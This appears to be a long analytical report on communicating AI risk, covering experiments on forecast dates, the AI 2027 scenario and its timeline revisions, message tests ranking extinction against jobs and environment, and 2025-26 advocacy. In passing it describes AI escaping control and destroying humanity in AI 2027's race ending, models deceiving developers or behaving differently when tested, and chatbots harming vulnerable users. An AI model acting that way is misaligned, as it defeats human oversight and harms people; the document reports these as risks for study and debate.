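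The simplest reading is that hearing experts predict widespread automation worried people a little, whatever the predicted year. Only the rise for 2060 was statistically significant, but the rise for 2026 could be nearly the same size, so the difference in significance does not establish that 2060 was the more worrying date.

It is possible to work out roughly how large an effect the study could have missed. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the 95% interval around the difference between two groups would extend this far either side of the estimate:

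1.96 × √(0.25 / 610 + 0.25 / 610) ≈ 0.056, or about 5.6 points.

It would be about 4.6 points for the three date groups combined, compared with the control group. The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis had an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or some 14 points on a question like this, which the study would almost certainly have detected. But the study could easily have missed a three-point gain, which a campaign reaching millions of people might still want.

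Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. But Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column about a different experiment, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. It also made them plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

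These results may be compatible. The column is about what workers want once they feel threatened. Menon and Zhang wanted to measure the effects of believing that the danger is near, but their participants hardly changed their minds about when automation would arrive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling people a near date does not change their policy views, and much weaker evidence about what people would want if they believed it.

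### Did people find 2026 hard to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since a nurse in spring 2024 could look around her ward, see nothing that resembled a replacement for her, and dismiss the 2026 forecast. Roniger's fear article had a similar credibility problem.

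Americans tend to expect slower progress than specialists. In a 2026 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

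But credibility alone doesn't explain the result well. A hypothetical participant might expect automation to reach her job in 2045. If she gives the 2026 forecast a weight of 10% and her own view 90%, her estimate moves to about 2043. If she finds the 2060 forecast more believable and gives it a weight of 50%, her estimate moves to about 2052. The more she trusts the 2060 text, the later she should expect to lose her job, and the less she should worry now. Yet ScienceBlog describes the extra worry as being about job loss within the next decade.

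If credibility did matter, it probably affected whether people believed the general claim. A cautious date may have made it easier to accept that AI could replace nurses and engineers at all, after which people forgot or ignored the year. This fits GovAI's *Trend across time*, an earlier report on American attitudes to automation, which found that Americans did not expect labour market disruption to increase with time. If people don't connect the size of the problem with the date, changing the date will have little effect.

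Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers compared three texts on several outcomes. The 2030 text should have been more believable than the 2026 one, and it did not significantly raise worry either. That does not settle which explanation is right, because groups of this size could be too small to reveal a modest difference. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test the credibility of the forecasts. A future study could do so fairly cheaply by asking participants how believable each date was and by varying who made the forecast.

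### What a repeat might find

It is now the end of 2026, and the date of the nearest forecast in the experiment has arrived. AI has taken over some tasks, but the experiment's texts described a larger change. Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work* reports an Epoch AI and Ipsos poll of 2,000 American adults, in which one in five full-time workers said that AI had taken over parts of their job. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* still treats large-scale job displacement as uncertain.

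A fair replication would use a date about two years away, which is now 2028. The effect might be larger than in the original study, since many people have now watched AI do part of their work. But it might just as plausibly be smaller, because a control group today will already have seen many such dates in the news.

It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to extinction. Job loss should have been a good subject for showing that nearness matters, because a worker near retirement has a strong personal reason to fear automation in 2026 and none to fear it in 2060. On the other hand, people may already have firm opinions about basic income, an old argument about work and welfare. They are less likely to have firm opinions about AI safety research, and unformed opinions are easier to change. The credibility problem is probably worse for extinction, because readers must accept both an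 unprecedented event and a near date.

The question about AI research funding doesn't fill this gap because, like Bingaman's index, it doesn't separate safety research from AI research in general.

### AI 2027

Unlike the short text in which Menon and Zhang changed one date, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a whole story with dated events. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then its AI research. During 2027 it goes from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. In the "race" ending, the AI escapes control and destroys humanity, while in the "slowdown" ending, people act in time to prevent this.

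AI 2027 states that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is accuracy. It also aimed to start a broad conversation, offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and was published with audio and video versions. It can fairly be studied as communication, although it was not presented as a campaign and lacks the call to act that completes urgency framing.

Construal level theory would favour this approach, because a month-by-month story is a very concrete forecast. The drawback is that no single detail is likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details that it knew were unlikely. He recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop. Readers may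 remember the story without remembering how unlikely he thought such details were.

The title caused a similar problem. 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, but their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how both can be true:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
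| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | 100% |

In this forecast, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the forecaster sees a 74% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2027. The median, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in 2029.

Around the start of 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a new forecasting model, and the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of substantial errors in this and other reports. Journalists had compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The group conceded that the comparison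 was tricky because it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### The dates move back

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts in the other direction, bringing forward the dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030, according to the longer text by Kokotajlo (2026).

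In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put a 50% chance on such an AI arriving before 2029.

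The group also compares real events with the scenario, using a scale on which 1 means progress is keeping pace with the story and 0.5 means it is half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the figure at roughly 0.65 in February, and later data raised it to about 0.75. By August, the range was 0.7 to 0.9 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

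The November update is more dramatic, but it concerns only one measure. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculate from this that AI sped up progress by 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range for the overall speed ran from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The group published quickly "given the urgency of the topic" and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Even so, a scenario that newspapers treated as postponed in January looked close to schedule by November.

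The biggest error Kokotajlo's group made was expecting AI to become more salient to the public. The survey they chose to measure this had not moved by August. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that the survey was more trustworthy than their impression, since they mostly come across people who already react to AI news. I think the commenter has the stronger argument, and Kokotajlo's group agreed that outsiders with nothing else to go on should trust the survey more. By that measure, the scenario did not raise AI's rank among public concerns, whatever effect it had on informed readers.

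### Reasons to say that it is soon

People who expect transformative AI within a few years have a simple reason to tell others: they think it is true. A campaigner who privately expects it in 2028 but talks only about "the coming decades" is misleading the public about the part of the forecast that matters most to them. Sceptics can't dismiss such beliefs as hype, either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had overestimated it, and only slightly.

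Critics can still object to how campaigners use dates. Honesty requires campaigners to state both their forecast and how uncertain it is, and a single year in a title leaves out the uncertainty. But a full probability distribution is hard to remember, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to avoid the vagueness of most talk about the future.

Another argument is that research takes years. A new programme might need a year to raise money, another to hire people and three more to produce results that engineers can use. If transformative AI is three years away, only work that has already begun can help much. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025) points out that even traditional sceptics now expect human-level AI within about twenty years, and argues that technical and policy work must therefore start immediately.

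This is a good argument for funding research, and it doesn't depend on a frightening date. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 can accept it, which also makes it harder to discredit. Rethink Priorities suggested something similar in reply to people who say "not yet". A very near date can weaken the case, because a five-year research programme looks pointless to someone who expects transformative AI in two years. Donors who believe short timelines may also choose faster projects.

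The remaining argument is that a short timeline can justify funding research now even if a longer one is more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 70% chance that it takes fifteen. Research funded now can help in either case, but research funded five years from now would be too late in the first. A government could therefore reasonably act on the 30% chance. This is difficult to explain to the public because many people will hear "it could be here in three years" as "it will be here in three years". If it takes fifteen, as is more likely in this example, most of them would conclude that the campaigners had been wrong.

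### When the date passes

Anthropic may soon provide a test of the crying-wolf objection. The company has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will have proved clearly false by the middle of that year. It also criticizes Anthropic for leaving unclear what probability it had in mind, since some of the company's statements sound like more than 50% and others don't.

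The same post shows that a missed date might mean little. Even the sceptical forecast in this dispute, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was that by early 2027 AI might double the speed of research engineering inside leading companies and would usually succeed on tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. A newspaper reader who learns only that the date was missed will have a poor idea of what the two sides disagreed about.

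In reply, campaigners can point to Todd's finding that people would have done well to expect whatever company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen. Forecasters can miss a date and still be closer to the truth than those who laughed at them. They can also publish probabilities and revise them openly, as Kokotajlo's group does. This seems to protect them only partly, because several newspapers reported a revision as a retreat in early 2026. Nobody has measured whether readers then trusted the forecasters less or cared less about AI risk, so the objection, though reasonable, rests so far on headlines and common sense.

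A campaign could avoid the problem by giving no date, as the Doomsday Clock does. It would then have to rely on how severe the risk is, and would have no answer to people who say that AI is not a threat yet.

### Haste, resignation and racing

Urgency may also produce bad policy. *In the Long Run* (2024), by the political scientist Jonathan White, argues that democratic politics suffers when time seems scarce and demands seem non-negotiable. Legislators who believe they have eighteen months will hold fewer hearings and listen to fewer opponents, and may write rules for a technology that then develops differently.

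Governments can limit the damage from hasty decisions with measures that expire or are easy to reverse. Waiting is also risky, because a law written in the week after an accident would be even hastier. Research funding is one of the safer things to decide quickly, because a disappointing grant wastes some money, while a bad law can last for decades. But even research budgets can grow too quickly, as the President's science advisers warned about nanotechnology.

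Some people may give up if they are told that catastrophe is near. Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, found that people with an apocalyptic outlook were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. As with the pessimistic high-school seniors of the 1980s, this is a correlation, and people who already feel powerless may be drawn to apocalyptic ideas. Still, it suggests that campaigns that give a date for transformative AI also need to offer a course of action. Kokotajlo's group has since published proposals for American regulation and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around a deliberate slowdown.

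The race objection is different because it applies even if everyone believes the forecast. A minister who hears that AI will transform military power within three years learns of a possible advantage as well as a danger. If she doubts that rivals will hold back, building faster may be the sensible response. Boyer made the same complaint about the atomic scientists' warnings. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, disputes the premise that AI will transform military power so quickly. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that their effects on national power took a long time to appear. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding accepts that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. If it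 is not, campaigners who stress that transformative AI is near are encouraging a race for an advantage that will come slowly anyway.

Defenders of urgency can answer that the race to build AGI was already under way without them. By the time *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly predicted AGI within five years. If people worried about safety had stayed silent, investors and ministers would have heard only about the rewards of AGI. The scenario's "race" ending is also an argument against racing, because the winner loses control of what it has built and gains nothing.

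Events so far give the objection limited support. AI 2027 predicted in its chapter "China Wakes Up" that by mid-2026 the Chinese state would merge its AI projects and put great effort into acquiring computing power. In August 2026 its authors judged that this had not happened. It may still happen, but it would then be hard to tell whether officials were reacting to the warnings or to the AI systems themselves.

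## Extinction compared with jobs, children and the environment as campaign themes

Campaigners who find that dates persuade few people can instead change the harm they mention first. Two groups of researchers have compared extinction with more familiar harms, such as lost jobs and damage to the environment, as reasons to act, and extinction ranked last both times. Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about everyday harms even if extinction worries them most.

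### Eighteen messages, best and worst

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three short messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans in an online survey to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

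They used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method makes participants choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets an agreeable person give every message four out of five.

The number of times each message appeared was about:

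1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,540

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If people chose a message as best 1,000 times and as worst 700 times (invented figures) in 3,540 appearances, it would score (1,000 − 700) / 3,540, or about +0.08.

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

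These scores rank the messages against each other and do not show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages must average zero. Suppose a message about jobs would make 12% more people sign a petition and a message about extinction 8% more. Both messages would work, but extinction could still finish last with a negative score. The ranking would look the same if neither message persuaded anyone. Distinguishing these cases would require a control group, which this survey did not have.

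Participants were also predicting their own behaviour. In the Extinction Rebellion trial, people said they preferred polite requests, but the urgent advertisements got more clicks.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message, in which a user recalled AI being a good therapist but eventually making them doubt reality. Without that message, the theme averaged zero, which is middling. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so that theme's result probably depends less on wording. Still, a ranking can help a campaign that can afford only one advertisement choose a theme.

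### Social Change Lab's trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned experiments with eight groups and about 1,600 participants that would record real acts, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors can back such projects, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it.

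A larger trial with a preregistered design followed in March 2026. Social Change Lab randomly assigned what 3,467 British adults read about the harms of AI, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The top harm's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled the results, so the meaning of a 14 depends on where they put zero. For example, willingness might have run from 0 to 10 and averaged 6.0 among people who read about the environment. If the index expresses every average as a percentage of the highest one, people who read about extinction averaged 0.84. But if zero on the index stands for a control group that averaged 5.0, they averaged 5.14. Something like the second case is more believable, because a short text about extinction is unlikely to leave people only one-seventh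 as willing to act as a short text about the environment. The index is therefore good evidence of how the harms rank, but it can't reliably show how much they differ.

By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is the most concrete behaviour in either study, but the figure combines participants who read different messages, so it does not show that the environment produced more signatures than extinction did. A difference between groups would also have been hard to detect. If the trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and the 95% interval around a difference in signing rates would extend nearly 6 points either side, so a gap between 24% and 28% could easily have gone undetected.

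The index also cannot substitute for the missing signatures. In recent experiments, AI chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but researchers found no correlation between how much the chatbots changed people's attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. A theme that scores well on stated willingness may therefore be no better than others at getting people to sign a petition.

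The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) summarizes Social Change Lab's research differently, reporting that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern and was therefore the harm most likely to prompt protest. That inference is doubtful, because if people were most worried about warfare but most willing to act on the environment, worry was a poor predictor of action. The same may be true of jobs, since people in many surveys mention job loss first when asked about AI, yet it came well behind the environment in this research.

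The results probably also depend on when the trial was run. In its open-ended answers, anger about child safety surged during the week when the scandal over Grok peaked. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children. A trial run a month earlier might have produced a slightly different ranking of the harms.

| Theme | Americans' ranking, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
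|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 (highest) |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Children, relationships | Children second | Relationships 38 |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 (lowest) |

Both studies found that extinction is a weak theme for the general public, though they used different methods in different countries. Their findings on what to use instead are much less consistent. The American researchers did not test the environment, and the British category of relationships covers adults as well as children, which may be why that category did badly.

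### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. They call their use of these theories "inferential" because nobody had tested any of them on warnings about AI.

One explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they defend themselves by avoiding the subject or clinging to their existing worldview. On this account, a message such as "everyone dies" gets people's attention but then makes them less receptive.

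The replication project Many Labs 4 cast some doubt on terror management theory itself. Researchers at 21 laboratories had students write about either their own death or a neutral topic, then rate the writers of essays for and against the United States. The theory predicts that students who have thought about death will favour the pro-American writer more strongly, but overall they did not. Some of the theory's defenders dispute how the project analysed its data, but campaigners cannot treat the effect as settled.

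The message test does not fit the theory well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve mass death, did better than messages about inequality, which do not involve death. People also readily name ways humanity might end. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, 58% mentioned climate change and 42% nuclear or similar weapons. Only 9% mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters. In Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, frightening health messages, many of them about deadly diseases, made people somewhat more likely to accept the advice.

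Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who adds the first year's gain again in each of the next two years expects only 22-fold growth. Trippenbach and his co-authors think this makes stories like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why jobs came first, since large-scale job loss depends on the same rapid progress. Menon and Zhang's experiment also weakens this explanation. They gave people a date for transformative AI, so people didn't have to extrapolate, and policy views did not change.

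The last and most plausible of the three is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and most people have a job or know a child. However, the original finding is about memory, and a campaign needs people to act.

Even so, the messages that did best were not always about the most personal harms. People without children ranked the children messages second. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. King's College London found in a 2026 survey that Britons were somewhat less worried about AI's effect on their own jobs than about its effect on jobs in general. The Britons in Social Change Lab's trial were most willing to act on environmental harm, though presumably few of them lived next to a data centre.

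The Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries supports the same conclusion. Its analysts sorted respondents into 20 clusters by their answers to 15 questions, then picked out the clusters whose members worried about AI and often took part in civic action. Members of one such cluster, the "World Guardians", are fairly affluent, vote, sign petitions, and mostly think their own jobs are safe from AI. They worry about future generations and AI in warfare.

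A simpler explanation, which the message test could not examine, is that many people do not believe AI will cause extinction and so are unlikely to sign a petition to prevent it. This disbelief was among the most common reasons people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement. People would also be less likely to sign if they doubted that a petition would work. A petition with 1,800 signatures helped to stop a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but it is harder to see how one would stop a superintelligence.

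Trippenbach's group suggests that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. If so, campaigners should give up on that message, whereas they could try better arguments if the problem is that people don't believe it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a test of a longer argument. An audience at Harvard University heard a talk on AI existential risk and then a two-person conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of people who had known least about the subject changed most. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who spend an evening on AI risk are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% shows, and there was no control group. The event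 shows that some people can engage with extinction for an hour and become more worried, but it is weak evidence of how someone would react to one sentence on a phone.

### Whether worry about losing control has fallen

Campaigners who want to drop the extinction message sometimes also argue that it has already failed, because the public is no more worried than before. They cite two different figures and credit both to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI is "holding steady" at around 60%. Other campaigners say concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings of extinction multiplied.

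The Seismic Foundation ran its survey once, in June 2025, so that survey alone cannot show a change over two years. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, probably with different wording and perhaps in different countries. The 36% and the 60% probably also come from different questions. Someone might say they are concerned about losing control of AI when asked only about that, but leave it out when picking their main worries from a list.

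The claim that worry is "holding steady" has a similar weakness, because it compares the Seismic survey with a British government survey from 2023. To measure a trend, pollsters must ask similar samples the same question at least twice. Until they do, there is no good evidence here that worry about losing control halved, and only weak evidence that it stayed level. Even if worry did fall, that would not show that the warnings caused the fall.

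### The argument for leading with everyday harms

The case for campaigning on everyday harms rests on voters' existing priorities rather than on those figures. Voters already care more about jobs, children and electricity bills than about AI. If campaigners show them how AI affects these things, they will press politicians to act on AI, and the resulting laws can reduce larger dangers too.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about laws. Trippenbach and his co-authors give the example of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Laws to prevent this might require companies to test a system before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could use the same powers on a system that might help someone build a weapon or might escape its developers' control. An agency set up to audit chatbots for teenagers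 would already have staff, legal powers and working relations with the companies by the time a more dangerous system appeared.

There is some evidence that such stories move people. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, according to Trippenbach's group. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. People make such searches unprompted, but search volume is volatile, as the group concedes, and a week of searches for a news story does not amount to a movement.

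Opposition to data centres has gone further. By spring 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them, mostly over water, noise and the price of electricity. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety advocates see bipartisan discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity. For a decade their wealthy donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions.

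The approach can also bring in people put off by the extinction message. One forum user, replying to a campaigner who made this argument, wrote that the case for extinction risk was wrong and that a movement devoted to it would only help AI companies with their marketing, but that they would join a movement against the harms AI is already causing.

### Whether anger about data centres reaches safety research

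Supporters of campaigning on several AI concerns together often point to the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into one cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise cites climate campaigners, who tied immediate harms to a long-term risk. In climate change, the two share a physical cause. The emissions that worsen this summer's heatwave will also warm the planet in 2080, so cutting them helps with both. A data centre's demand for water and a model's tendency to deceive its developers have much less in common, and a company can fix the first without changing the second.

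After the outcry over electricity bills, Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs that its data centres create, and most of the large technology companies signed a similar pledge, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. If the companies keep these promises, many residents will have what they wanted. Residents who block a data centre may slow AI development a little, or the data centre may just move to another county. Neither the pledges nor a blocked data centre would fund AI safety research.

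Earlier campaigns had similar results. The scare over nuclear fallout helped produce a test ban but no disarmament, and nanotechnology safety funding went to particles rather than grey goo. Officials had good reasons for that choice, but it still suggests that funding goes to the harms people are complaining about.

Writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab judged that protests over particular harms from AI remained "disparate and localized" and had not joined into anything like the climate movement. These harms included the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified.

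Some laws have broadened. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of the British teenager Molly Russell, and her death strengthened the campaign for the Online Safety Act. In 2026 the government said it would extend the Act to AI chatbots, which would broaden the law, but only to another source of harmful content.

California comes closer to what the strategy needs. In 2025 its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But legislators had already passed a stronger bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed, so concern about chatbots probably wasn't what drew their attention to the issue.

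Trippenbach and colleagues accept most of this. They write that mobilisation over everyday harms does not automatically extend to catastrophic ones, and that campaigns could get no further than age limits or content warnings. Companies might also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. They still think this mobilisation is necessary.

Like their wider case for mobilising voters, this fits regulation better than research. Participants in both studies were asked about acts such as signing a petition, but not whether they wanted more spending on AI safety research. The petition in the British trial was for regulation. A law that requires safety tests can help research indirectly by creating demand for people who know how to test. But the tests would cover what the law requires, and checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm teaches researchers little about whether a much more capable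 system would behave differently when it detected a test.

Anger might even reduce support for funding safety research. A voter who resents AI companies could see a grant for making AI safer as a subsidy to them. Some philosophers hope to use such resentment to win a lasting ban on advanced AI. They propose that labour movements, roused by mass job losses, should press for an international ban on frontier AI research. It is still unclear whether angry voters would favour safety research, oppose it or not care, but an inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could show some people a message about data centres and others a message about extinction, then ask everyone to divide some of their payment for taking part between a safety research fund and a local charity.

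### Whether it is honest

Campaigners can lead with a smaller worry without lying. A doctor who mainly fears that a patient will get lung cancer may start with the price of cigarettes, because the patient complains about money. What she says about the price is true and she believes it, and the patient would not feel cheated to learn that she was also thinking about cancer. Similarly, campaigners who think that chatbots harm some teenagers can honestly say so, even if they worry more about extinction.

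An organiser who wants to stop advanced AI might ask residents to oppose a data centre because of its water use. If the company then installs a cooling system that uses hardly any water and the organiser looks for another objection, the residents will reasonably conclude that water was a pretext. The campaign's opponents would gladly publicise this, and the next complaint about water would be less believable, even from people who meant it. A fair test of a campaign is whether its supporters would still have backed it if they had known the organiser's main reason.

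*From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so coverage of one suicide can make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. It then recommends stories of present harms for raising the salience of AI "regardless of how common they may be". This advice is uncomfortable because a true story can leave people with a false belief about how often such harms happen, and the method works partly because of that belief. Giving the numbers along with the story would help, though it would probably weaken the story's effect. Bereaved families also deserve to know what larger purpose a campaign is using their child's death for.

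Being open about the larger worry also has a practical advantage. Trippenbach and his co-authors say that spillover depends on campaigners deliberately presenting each everyday harm as a sign of a wider problem. Campaigners cannot do that while keeping quiet about the wider problem. A campaigner could say that companies release chatbots without knowing how they will treat a lonely 14-year-old, that the same companies do not know how much more powerful systems will behave, and that independent testing would help with both. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that mentioning extinction makes people care less about present harms, so adding the point about more powerful systems may do little to reduce sympathy for the point about chatbots. It might make the campaigner less credible to people who think extinction is far-fetched. Neither study tested a combined message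 like this.

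## Books, online video and protest in 2025 and 2026

While some campaigners began to lead with AI's effects on jobs and children, others warned the public about extinction more bluntly than before. In 2025 and 2026 they used a book, an open letter, sponsored videos, meetings with legislators and street protests. They can count views, signatures and marchers, but few have measured whether they changed anyone's mind.

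### Why advocates turned to the public

For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, this effort supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

That approach suits campaigners for research better than campaigners for a ban, who need political support. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) argues that countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent it unless officials and the public understand the danger, and that hardly any of them do yet. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, came to a similar view after founding the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can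 evade human control. A couple of years later, he decided that there was plenty of such research but too few people explaining it.

Campaigners also had little hope of matching the industry's access to ministers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by the forum user lgonza, counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one such meeting. Campaigners could reach backbench legislators and voters more easily than ministers.

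### A book and a statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals that AI systems end up with after training. They think a superintelligence built this way would probably have goals that leave no room for people, and would be able to achieve them. They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. The book describes a severe threat and calls for action, as urgency framing does, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when the disaster would happen.

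A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, launched a shorter statement, as reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include Geoffrey Hinton and range from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total later reached about 134,000, roughly four times that of the pause letter.

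Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A company would probably see little difference, since nobody knows how long scientists would take to agree. But on Russell's reading, safety research matters because only research could produce the consensus that would lift the prohibition. Unlike the pause letter, the statement contains no call to fund that research.

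The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who didn't choose the status quo, presumably even people who had no opinion or wanted only modest rules. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement.

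### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk based on the book at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's survey answers from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

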